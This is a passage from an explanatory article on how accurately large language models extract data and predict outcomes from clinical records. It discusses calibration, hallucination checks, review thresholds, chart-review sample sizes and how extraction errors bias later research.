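| Admission to intensive care | F1 0.81 | 0.52 |
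| Admission to hospital | F1 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Unplanned admission after day surgery | F1 0.61 | 0.45 |
| ASA class | F1 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Time in the recovery room | 49 minutes off | 36 minutes |
| Length of hospital stay | 4.5 days off | 5.4 days |
| Length of intensive care stay | 1.1 days off | 1.1 days |

The low score for ASA class is less bad than it looks, because anaesthetists agree only moderately on the rating. When the prompt included examples and reasoning, the model's wrong ratings were almost always off by one level. Unplanned admissions may be hard to predict because, as Chung and colleagues suggest, they depend mostly on what happens during the operation, which notes written beforehand cannot include.

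GPT-4 Turbo was worst at predicting durations. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, its predictions for time in the recovery room clustered on a few values and rarely exceeded 180 minutes. The researchers suspect that it had memorised typical stays from hospital websites and textbooks. Adding examples and reasoning spread the predictions out but did not make them more accurate. Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with a baseline that always guesses the mean is slightly unfair, because the baseline uses the average for the test patients, which GPT-4 Turbo was not given.

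*ClinicRealm* had a similar result for COVID-19 patients in Wuhan. In the April tests, GPT-4o's estimates of patients' remaining hospital stay were off by an average of 14.6 days, compared with 4.1 days for CatBoost trained on ten patients. Part of GPT-4o's error may come from the prompt, which defined length of stay as the time from admission to discharge, whereas the published paper describes the target as the days remaining.

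The F1 of 0.86 for death needs more caution than any other figure in the table. It came from prompts with 10 or 20 examples, and F1 was only 0.74 with instructions alone. Chung and colleagues report that the model correctly predicted at least 93% of deaths with every prompt, so an F1 of 0.74 implies that it also predicted death for more than half of the patients who survived.

About half of the patients in this test had died, because the researchers deliberately balanced the sample. Among all 137,535 operations from which they drew it, the death rate was 0.3%. The prompt with 20 examples correctly cleared 81% of survivors. If its accuracy stayed the same in 10,000 ordinary operations, the result would be:

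| | Patients | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 30 | 28 |
| Survived | 9,970 | about 1,900 |

Only about 1 in 70 warnings would be right, and F1 would fall from 0.86 to about 0.03, even though the model had not changed. A hospital might still use such warnings to decide which patients to review more closely, but it could not reasonably tell those patients that they were likely to die.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on tabular data still score higher than GPT-4 Turbo. Models trained on medical text can also predict outcomes well from preoperative notes. *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*, a 2026 review, describes a test of three such models on nearly 85,000 operations. Their AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for six complications, including death within 30 days, and was comparable to that of an established surgical risk calculator.

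### When the ranking is good but the numbers are wrong

AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so it doesn't test calibration. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk of death and another 900 patients a 20% risk. In the first group 30 patients die, and in the second 9 die. The AUROC is 0.85, which many researchers would call good, since most of the deaths are in the group with the higher risk. But the stated risks imply 260 deaths, and only 39 patients die. A doctor who used the 80% figure to advise a family about whether to continue treatment would be badly misled.

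If the hospital knew these results, it could correct the model by replacing 80% with 30% and 20% with 1%. The AUROC would stay at 0.85, and the calibration would be perfect for these patients. This correction, called recalibration, requires patients whose outcomes are known, so the predictions would then depend on some local data.

Researchers often measure the accuracy of probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ (1 if it happened, 0 if not):

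Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, the correction reduces the score from 0.087 to 0.030. But a model that gave all 1,000 patients a 0% risk would score 0.039, which is better than the uncorrected model, even though it can't tell any two patients apart. The Brier score therefore reflects more than calibration, and a low score means little when the outcome is rare.

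Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured both scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. The models predicted whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and whether an emergency patient in MIMIC-IV would move to intensive care within 24 hours. Each model received 1,500 records per task and output a probability for each record. The researchers also trained a conventional model based on decision trees.

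| | Going home: AUROC | Going home: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Trained decision trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

Giving every patient a 50% chance produces a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-4 scored 0.251 when predicting who would go home, so by this measure its probabilities were no better than giving everyone 50%. GPT-3.5's AUROC for intensive care was close to chance, even though its Brier score of 0.060 was much better than GPT-4's 0.219. It may have given nearly everyone a low risk, like the example model that always predicts 0%.

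Calibration was easier to see in plots of stated probability against observed frequency. The trained model's curve followed the ideal line almost exactly, while both GPT models' curves were far from it. Giving the models five worked examples improved GPT-4's Brier scores but worsened GPT-3.5's on both tasks.

The data probably made these tasks especially hard for a general-purpose model. Many of the Vanderbilt inputs came from audit logs, which record how staff use the EHR software, and the researchers entered −1 for missing numbers. A general-purpose model has to guess what such inputs mean, whereas a trained model can learn this from thousands of patients.

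GPT-4 ranked patients much better when doctors had already chosen the relevant facts. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a study that gave GPT-4 16 measures from established scores for patients who reached hospital care alive after a cardiac arrest. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.85, comparable to the traditional scores. In another study, it predicted which patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube within 48 hours with an AUROC of 0.82, about as well as specialists and better than other physicians (0.66). AUROC measures how well the model ranked patients by risk, so these results don't establish whether its probabilities were accurate.

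The same is true of the main results in *ClinicRealm*, which scored predictions of death and readmission only by ranking. Clinicians also reviewed the reasoning in 100 outputs from the best model for each task. The models predicted death or readmission in 75 of these and were right in only 15, which suggests that even the best-ranking models raised four false alarms for every correct one. A different cut-off between "yes" and "no" would have changed these numbers, so they only hint at how well calibrated the models are.

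Overconfidence would be consistent with research on other medical tasks. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a 2025 study, cites evidence that models express high confidence whether or not their answers are correct. GPT-5 and its contemporaries may state more accurate probabilities than GPT-4 did, and later models may improve further. A high AUROC wouldn't show whether the probabilities are accurate, so a hospital would have to compare the stated risks with its own patients' outcomes.

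### Reasons that aren't in the record

Unlike conventional risk models, a language model can explain its forecast in ordinary sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that these explanations may be more useful to doctors than a risk score alone, though they had no reference standard for judging the explanations. With some of their prompts, GPT-4 Turbo gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

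Zhu and colleagues asked models to give their reasoning before each prediction, and five clinicians rated that reasoning from 1 to 5. For accuracy and safety, explanations of death predictions averaged 4.30 when the model used discharge summaries and 3.41 when it used tables. Explanations of readmission predictions from discharge summaries averaged only 2.80, although the best model's AUROC for that task was 0.876. A model can evidently rank patients well while giving reasons that clinicians find unreliable.

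The clinicians also marked specific errors. These included claims that were absent from the record or contradicted it, such as a disease the patient didn't have or a wrong laboratory value.

| Result of the forecast | Outputs | With an unsupported or contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the outcome | 15 | 0 |
| Correctly predicted no outcome | 24 | 0 |
| False alarm | 60 | 17 |
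| Missed the outcome | 1 | 0 |

All 17 factual errors were in false alarms. An invented disease could well have raised the stated risk, because the model wrote its reasoning before the number. The model may also have been already likely to give a high risk and produced facts to match. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody corrected the facts and reran the model.

The clinicians could also see what had happened to each patient, so they may have searched harder for mistakes in wrong forecasts and missed false statements in correct ones. The 100 outputs may also cover fewer than 100 patients. Each of the five clinicians rated 20 cases, and the paper reports how well they agreed with one another, which is possible only if they rated some of the same cases.

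Zhu and colleagues also conclude that models miss outcomes because of flawed reasoning, identifying the right risk factors but underestimating their combined weight. They base this conclusion on the single missed outcome in the table.

Wu and colleagues also found false or unsupported claims when they used an automated check on models' reasoning. Their rates include medical claims that are false in general, so they aren't directly comparable with the 17 in 100 from *ClinicRealm*.

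## Automatic checks on each extracted value

Filling in a 25-field form for 10,000 patients produces 250,000 values, too many for a hospital's doctors to check against the notes. Software can check every value and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. It can easily detect an invented sentence, but a true sentence about the wrong person is much harder to catch.

### Checking the format

Schema validation compares the model's output with the list of fields and permitted values, without using the note. A program confirms that the JSON is readable, every required field is present, and each value has the right type and lies within any limits. For the woman with the subdural bleed, it would reject "slightly raised" in a numeric field for the INR, or 130 if the schema set a maximum of 20. It would accept 3.1, although the note gives 1.3. Similar rules can reject a discharge date before the admission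 date, or a code that isn't in the official list.

Developers can also block any token that would break the schema, which leaves few format errors for validation to catch. With this constraint, even small models on ordinary computers almost always produce valid JSON, but they still get many diagnostic codes wrong.

### Matching a quotation to the note

A stronger check requires the model to quote the words that support each value. A program then searches the note for the quotation. Asking for the words works better than asking for their position in the text. *Using Synthetic Health Care Data to Leverage Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave wrong positions, so the researchers asked only for the words and found the positions themselves.

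Suppose the model returns "atrial fibrillation: yes" for the woman with the bleed and quotes "History of atrial fibrillation, on warfarin". The program rejects the value because those words are not in the note. If the model returns "stroke: yes" and quotes "died of a stroke", the value passes because the quote is in the note, even though the sentence begins with "Mother" and describes the patient's mother.

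The program also needs a rule for near matches. Most rules ignore harmless differences in capitalization and line breaks. Looser rules accept any quotation that is similar enough to a passage in the note. These are riskier because they could accept a quotation such as "INR 1.8 today" when one character is wrong.

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) tested quotation matching on real records. Llama 3.1 8B searched 578 notes on adults under 50 in Dallas for six symptoms, such as rectal bleeding and weight loss, and for a family history of colorectal cancer. This gave 4,033 claims, one for each note and finding. The system first compared each quotation with the note. The same model then read the note to judge whether the passage supported the claim, taking into account negation, dates and who had the symptom.

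The system flagged 367 claims. At most 67 had a quotation that was missing, absent from the note or only a weak match, while 222 failed the check on meaning. In one case, the model answered "yes" for abdominal pain but accurately quoted a passage about bright red blood from the rectum. The system kept its original answer for 226 of the 367 claims, so not every flag was a real error. Still, judging by these counts, the model seems to have misapplied real text much more often than it invented text.

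Newer models are very good at copying text, but the text they copy does not always support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer questions from clinical guidelines and support every claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 provided a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but according to a model that judged the answers, the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 provided one for 98.3% of its claims, and its quotations fully supported 75.6%.

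Most of the unsupported claims were probably true, but Claude Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little to support them. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The gap may be smaller for patient records, because an extracted value usually contains one fact, while a claim in a guideline answer can contain several. But a hospital that counts matching quotations would give Claude Opus 5 a nearly perfect score regardless of the gap.

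Quotation matching also can't confirm a "not documented" answer or catch an omitted drug such as amlodipine, because the model gives no quotation to check. To address this, Hooman and colleagues searched the note for other names for each symptom whenever the model answered "no", and flagged 189 claims.

### Asking more than once

A guessed value may change from one run to the next, so a team can run the same prompt several times, or several prompts once each, and keep the most common answer. Any value on which the answers disagree is doubtful.

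The benefit of taking a majority vote across prompts depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each of three prompts gives a wrong answer to a yes/no question for 10% of notes. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong for only 2.8% of notes (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If each prompt has the same 10% error rate, but 6% of notes cause all three to give a wrong answer and only the remaining errors are random, the majority is wrong for about 6.5% of notes. In most of those cases, all three answers agree.

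Prompting ChatGPT three times would probably not have fixed its confusion of "streaky shadow" with spiculation in the Chinese CT reports, because without the definition it would likely have given the same wrong answer each time.

Islam, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Prompt Ensemble for Reliable Medical Entity Recognition from EHRs*, report an F1 of 0.95 on the 2010 i2b2 data when GPT-4o's outputs from three prompts were combined by vote. A program grouped similar phrases from the three outputs and kept a label if at least two prompts produced it. The prompts contained labelled examples in different forms, so the method wasn't zero-shot.

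The 0.95 measures only whether GPT-4o correctly labeled the concepts it had already found, so it is much less impressive than it looks. The table shows how many of the 190 concepts in the single test document GPT-4o found.

| Prompt | Items returned | Items matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 76 | 71 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| One labelled document | 121 | 108 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
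| 100 labelled sentences | 117 | 112 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| A list of labelled concepts | 139 | 123 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Vote among the three prompts with examples | 75 | 70 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

When missed concepts are counted, the vote had an F1 of about 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the prompt with the list of concepts. The vote discarded many correct items that only one prompt had found. Even its precision was lower than that of the prompt with labelled sentences. For labelling alone, the vote scored 0.95, barely better than two of the prompts it combined, which scored 0.94. These results come from one document, so they don't establish how well voting works in general, but they show that it can lose a lot of recall for very little gain.

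### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is simple when a field has fixed values. In free text, "AF", "atrial fibrillation" and "an irregular heartbeat called AF" are the same answer, and a program that compares words would count three. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. They ask a model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The spread across the groups is the semantic entropy:

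SE = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

Here P(C) is the probability of meaning C. If the vendor doesn't reveal token probabilities, P(C) can be the share of answers with that meaning.

Suppose a form asks why the woman with the bleed was taking warfarin, and her note doesn't explain it. The model answers ten times. Five answers mean atrial fibrillation, three mean an earlier clot in the leg and two mean an artificial heart valve. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03, which is high enough to suggest guessing. But atrial fibrillation is a common reason for taking warfarin, so a model might well give it all ten times. The entropy would then be −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as if the model had copied the answer correctly from the note each time.

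Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and say that it doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version based only on wording.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to health records. The questions covered trivia, life sciences and arithmetic, and the researchers withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. In extraction, the model always has the note, so its errors may more often be misreadings, which could be more consistent than guesses from memory.

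### The model's own confidence

A model's token probabilities can also serve as a warning, without the need to ask it the same question repeatedly. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a radiology task. A radiologist who suspects a diagnosis from a brain scan rarely has time to read the patient's earlier notes, so the researchers had two open models, Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral 7B, search them for supporting evidence. The records came from MIMIC-III and from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

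For each note, the researchers asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the patient was at risk of the condition and, in a separate prompt, whether the patient had it. They sent a second prompt asking for the evidence only if the model answered "yes". They compared this method with a single prompt that requested both the answer and the explanation, using 40 notes and conditions that the patients didn't have. With the single prompt, Flan-T5 correctly answered "no" for only 7.5% of the notes and Mistral for 27.9%. With separate prompts, both answered "no" every time.

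*mCodeGPT* also divides the work into steps, but it fills in a whole cancer form. It generates prompts from a hierarchy of cancer terms instead of asking for every field at once. The stepwise prompts were 94% accurate, compared with 87% for a single prompt, and they reduced the rate of misidentified or misplaced information from 10% to 5%. However, the test used 1,000 synthetic notes. Accuracy could be lower on real notes, which contain copied text and contradictions that synthetic ones may lack.

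Three radiologists then checked the evidence that Ahsan and colleagues' models produced. They rated 47.7% of Mistral's evidence useful on the MIMIC-III records and 59.0% on the Boston records. Flan-T5 scored 41.5% and 48.4%. An older search method, which could only copy sentences from the notes, scored 34.4% and 39.7%.

On average, Flan-T5 hallucinated 9.4% of its evidence and Mistral 4.9%. Some of the hallucinated evidence was the kind a radiologist would look for. For a patient with suspected demyelination (damage to the coating of nerve fibres), Flan-T5 invented numbness and tingling in the arms and legs. For another patient, with possible tissue damage from cancer treatment, Mistral invented a history of such damage.

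The researchers calculated the probability the model had assigned to each piece of evidence it wrote, adjusted for length. Hallucinated evidence generally scored lower, and the AUROC was above 0.9 for both models. This is encouraging, but the radiologists assessed only about 320 pieces of evidence from 16 patient-diagnosis pairs. That implies around twenty hallucinations, so the true AUROC could be much lower.

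In Hooman and colleagues' study, confidence was much worse at identifying omissions. They measured Llama's uncertainty between "yes" and "no" and flagged 571 "no" answers with high uncertainty. Only 53 of these (9.3%) were wrong, compared with about 6% of all the system's "no" answers, so the flag was not much better than picking answers at random. When the system re-examined the flagged answers, it recovered 5 missed findings and added 35 false ones.

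This could be because an invented sentence contains many tokens, any of which may have a low probability, while a "no" is a single word. The uncertain notes were often ambiguous themselves. Neither approach works with models that don't return token probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### A second pass by the same model

*Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (Gero, Singh and colleagues, 2023) has a model check its own work, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. The model first looks for items it missed, then finds a passage to support each item, and finally removes any item that its passage doesn't support. In the paper's example, the model added liver fibrosis to a list of diagnoses, then removed it because doctors had ruled it out, according to the passage it found.

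The table shows the effect on finding medication names with GPT-3.5, using a prompt with five worked examples.

| Steps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| With a search for missed items | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.913 |
| With removal of unsupported items | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
| All steps | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.935 |

The step that looks for missed items adds some false ones, and the step that removes unsupported items also removes some true ones. The full sequence raised F1 by only 0.006 here, because the first answer was already good. Gains were larger on harder tasks such as extracting ICD-10 codes, where GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.487 to 0.533. The average gain across all models and tasks was 0.056.

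In a test on abstracts of clinical trials, not patient notes, GPT-4's supporting passages overlapped 93% of the time with passages that people had marked. Any overlap counted, so a passage could count even if it left out a "no" at the start.

Hooman and colleagues' system extends this approach with up to five rounds of checking and correction. The checks raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849 and left recall almost unchanged at 0.70. They corrected 98 wrong labels but made 35 correct ones wrong. The benefit was very uneven across symptoms. For rectal pain, where the first answers included many false positives, the checks corrected 43 labels and introduced 8 errors. For diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss together, they corrected 7 labels and introduced 15 errors. A team might do better to use such checks only on fields where it has found that the model produces many false positives.

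A simple program based on word lists and ConText, a 2009 algorithm for detecting negation, had nearly the same precision (0.846) on these notes but a recall of only 0.613. One clinician assigned all the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

### Checking claims against the whole record

A different model from the one that wrote the text can also check it. In Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues' *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), GPT-4 was asked to mark every unsupported passage in 100 summaries that Llama 2 and GPT-4 had written for patients. It found only 21.5% of the hallucinations that two medical students had marked, and 13.0% of the passages it flagged were actual hallucinations. A program that looked for medical terms missing from the source found about as many hallucinations, but only 3.4% of its flags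 were correct.

The students also had trouble identifying hallucinations. Each spent about 12 minutes on a summary, and only 59% of the hallucinations in their final list had been found independently by both. Some of GPT-4's supposed false alarms may therefore have been defensible.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that makes checking easier by splitting a text into separate claims and searching the patient's record for up to 50 facts relevant to each one. Llama 3.1 70B then classifies each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's intubation. The nursing notes recorded that the intubation was for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the claim "not supported". A team could check a database in the same way by turning each value into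 a sentence, such as "The patient has had a stroke."

The researchers tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Three clinicians judged each statement. Their majority view became the reference standard, with further review where they disagreed. The table gives VeriFact's best results on text written by a model.

| Unit | VeriFact's agreement with the reference standard | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
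|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts. The comparison is not quite fair, because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with another individual. If two clinicians each answer a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, they agree with each other only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). By the same arithmetic, the clinicians in this study would have been right about 92% of the time for sentences and 94% for single claims. VeriFact would then be about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

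Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many hallucinations a checker catches, because most of the model-written statements were supported. This is one reason VeriFact's results look so much better than GPT-4's in Hegselmann and colleagues' test, which counted only the hallucinations.

The clinicians also disagreed most about unsupported claims. For single claims that at least one of the three had marked "not supported", average agreement was 34%. When one of three clinicians dissents, one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), so the figure suggests that often only one clinician had objected.

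VeriFact treats whatever is in the record as true. If it retrieves a 2019 entry about a penicillin allergy but not a 2023 test that ruled the allergy out, it will approve the outdated fact. It also checks only what a text includes, so it can't detect omissions.

Checkers that compare claims with current guidelines instead of patient records also raise many false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims that a checking model rejected were real hallucinations, and two checkers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.505). The system as a whole still worked fairly well because a false alarm led only to another round of correction, which is less of a burden than sending each one to a doctor. After those rounds, 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error.

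### Choosing which values a person reviews

Any of these checks can score how doubtful a value is. The hospital then sets a threshold, accepts the values below it and sends the rest to reviewers. A lower threshold leaves fewer errors in the database but gives the reviewers more work.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) sets out the usual measures. Coverage is the share of values that the system accepts without review. Selective risk is the share of those accepted values that are wrong:

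selective risk = wrong values accepted ÷ all values accepted

The caught-error rate is the share of all errors that the check sends to a reviewer. A system can have a low selective risk because the model makes few errors, so the caught-error rate better measures how well the check works.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives enough detail to work these out for one set of predictions. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

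| | Predictions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | about 3,615 | about 564 |
| Sent for review | about 1,385 | about 861 |
| All | about 5,000 | about 1,425 |

The check accepted 72.3% of the predictions (its coverage) and caught 60.4% of the errors by rejecting the rest. Reviewing the same number of predictions at random would have caught about 28% of the errors. Accuracy was 84.4% among the accepted predictions, compared with 71.5% overall. The other 15.6% of accepted predictions were wrong, a selective risk that would be too high for most research.

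Reviewers also make mistakes. If they corrected 70% of the errors they received, a figure the paper uses only for illustration, about 820 of the 1,425 errors would remain, most of them in unreviewed predictions.

Better scores can reduce the amount of review needed. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) covers lines of therapy, the successive treatments a patient receives for a disease. Its score depends on how often physicians have reviewed similar cases and whether they agreed. After each round of review, the model also receives the physicians' decisions as precedents. In a simulation, reaching a 5% error rate took 46% less review than choosing patients at random and 28% less than relying on the model's stated confidence. If random selection required reviewing 1,000 patients, stated confidence would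 require 750 and the new score 540. Stated confidence is therefore evidently of some use in choosing which patients to review, even if it is a poor guide to the actual chance of an error.

A low review rate can also mean that the system misses errors. Hooman and colleagues' system sent only 61 claims, or 1.5%, to a person. Its precision and recall imply that about 297 of its 4,033 final labels were wrong. Even if all 61 claims were errors and the reviewer corrected every one, about 236 wrong labels would remain among the claims the system accepted.

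## Measuring the error rate against human chart review

An automatic check can find some of a model's errors but can't show how many it missed. Estimating that number requires chart review, in which people read a sample of the records and compare what they find with the extracted values.

### Reading a sample of records

Reviewing every patient's chart is usually impractical (*Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation*, 2025), so teams check a subset. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a prostate cancer study, describes a typical design. Two clinically trained reviewers will independently read the charts of at least 200 patients, and the researchers will calculate the model's precision, recall and F1 for each variable against the reviewers' consensus. In 50 of those patients, they will re-examine cases where the model and the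 two reviewers don't all agree, and decide whether the record was ambiguous or whether a reviewer or the model made a mistake. Without this step, a reviewer's mistake would count as the model's error. Other studies send disagreements to a third reviewer, who ideally doesn't know which answer came from the model.

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, validated a much larger dataset, which Gemini models and ordinary code had extracted from 300,720 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They used a standard formula to decide how many cases to read:

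n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected accuracy, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of 6 percentage points, n is 171. For each of the summary's ten sections, three doctors divided 171 cases among themselves, and two doctors read 50 of those cases. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% (±3.8 points) for test results to 99.8% (±0.3 points) for allergies.

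Separate scores for each field are important because an average can hide a very weak one. Spaanderman and colleagues report an average of 0.81 for melanoma, but the score was 0.98 for the amount of tumour in a lymph node and only 0.30 for whether the report was a revision. Human raters agreed at 0.59 on the revision field.

In Schwethelm and colleagues' study, doctors saw the source text and the extracted values side by side. This is faster than filling in the form from scratch, but a reviewer who sees a plausible answer may accept it too readily. Having doctors read the records independently avoids this problem but takes more of their time. In *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, five oncologists annotated the records of 366 breast cancer patients, but the team had the resources to review only 37 patients' records a second time.

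Schwethelm and colleagues measured agreement between the doctors with Gwet's AC1, which avoids kappa's problem with very rare answers. For a yes/no judgement, the agreement expected by chance under AC1 is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. If two reviewers each answer "yes" for one of 100 notes, but not the same one, their kappa is just below zero and their AC1 is 0.98. The AC1 is too high, because they never agreed on a "yes". A high AC1 therefore doesn't show that two doctors would find the same errors.

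### Separate notes for writing the prompt

A team usually tries a prompt on some notes, looks at the errors and revises the prompt. If the team then reports the accuracy on those same notes, the figure will be too high, because some revisions only help with the notes they were based on. For example, a rule about "streaky shadows" is useful only where radiologists use that phrase.

Luck also inflates the result. If 20 prompts are each right 90% of the time, some will score above 90% on a set of 100 notes by chance, and others below. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 95%, and a team that reports this score will overstate the prompt's accuracy by about five points. With 1,000 notes, the overstatement would be about two points.

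Miao and colleagues measured their hallucination rate on the same notes they had used to choose the prompt, which can make the rate look lower than it would on new notes. This bias is probably small, because they tried only six prompts and did not choose among them by hallucination rate.

A team can set aside its test notes before writing the prompt, so that it tests the prompt on notes it hasn't seen. It should keep all of a patient's notes in the same set, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next and the team could otherwise see test text while writing the prompt. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) defines testing as a final evaluation on unseen data that researchers perform once. If the team reads the test errors and revises the prompt again, it needs new test notes.

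### What a small sample can rule out

Miao and colleagues' rate of 2.2% comes from two hallucinations in 93 notes. The usual margin of error would be 2.9 points either way, which puts the lower limit below zero. For rare errors, researchers can use an exact interval instead. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a sample of 93 would contain two or more hallucinations only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which the sample would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These limits are about 0.3% and 7.6%, so between 30 and 760 of 10,000 similar notes could contain a hallucination. Twenty hallucinations in 930 notes would give the same rate but a narrower interval, from 1.3% to 3.3%.

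A model may also make errors even if reviewers find none in a sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of checking n values without finding an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so finding no errors in 300 values is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. In a database of 250,000 values, a 1% error rate would mean 2,500 wrong values. Reviewers would have to check about 3,000 values without finding an error to lower the upper limit to 0.1%.

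These calculations assume that errors are independent. But a confusing note can produce several wrong values at once, so checking 300 values from 30 notes gives a less precise estimate of the error rate than checking 300 values from 300 notes.

### Rare conditions

When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false positives than true ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have the condition, and the model finds 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 190 patients who have the condition and 294 who don't.

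| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Model answers "no" | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 97% of the patients correctly, but only 39% of those it flags have the condition. If 20% of patients had the condition, 89% of those flagged by the same model would have it. For that share to reach 90% at a prevalence of 2%, the model would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

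The same model would have a precision of 97% on a balanced test set, like the one used for GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of death after surgery. A team should therefore report sensitivity and specificity, then use them to calculate precision at the prevalence in its own records.

Sensitivity is hard to measure when a condition is rare, because 200 random patients would include only about four who have it. The team could instead review 200 flagged patients and 200 unflagged ones. The flagged group would give a good estimate of precision. Reviewers would probably find no missed cases in the unflagged group, but that result is compatible with up to 1.5% of unflagged patients having the condition. Among 9,516 unflagged patients, that would mean 143 missed cases, so sensitivity could be as low as 57%.

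Reviewing charts in stages can save some work. *A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (2025) describes sampling charts in several waves, with software highlighting the relevant text, until the results meet a stopping rule. If reviewers read a larger share of one group's charts than another's, the researchers have to weight the results to match each group's proportion in the full database.

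### How errors distort later research

Researchers often use extracted data to study whether a condition affects an outcome. Suppose the rare condition doubles the risk of death, from 10% to 20%. Because 294 of the 484 flagged patients don't have it, the average risk in the flagged group is only 13.9%, compared with 10.0% among unflagged patients. A study that treated the model's answers as true would report a 39% increase in risk instead of a doubling.

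In this example, the errors are unrelated to who dies, so they only weaken a real association. Errors that are more common among patients who die can create a false association. These patients may have longer notes, which give the model more chances to produce a false "yes". Suppose the condition has no effect on the risk of death, but the false-positive rate is 6% for patients who die and 3% for those who survive. The risk of death would then be 15.2% among flagged patients and 9.7% among the others, so the condition would seem to raise the risk by more than half.

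*Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) warns that treating extracted variables as the truth can bias associations and make real ones harder to detect. This practice can also produce more false positives when the error rate differs between groups. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which covers business research, notes that such errors can reverse the direction of an effect.

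### Correcting the results

If a team knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct a simple count with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

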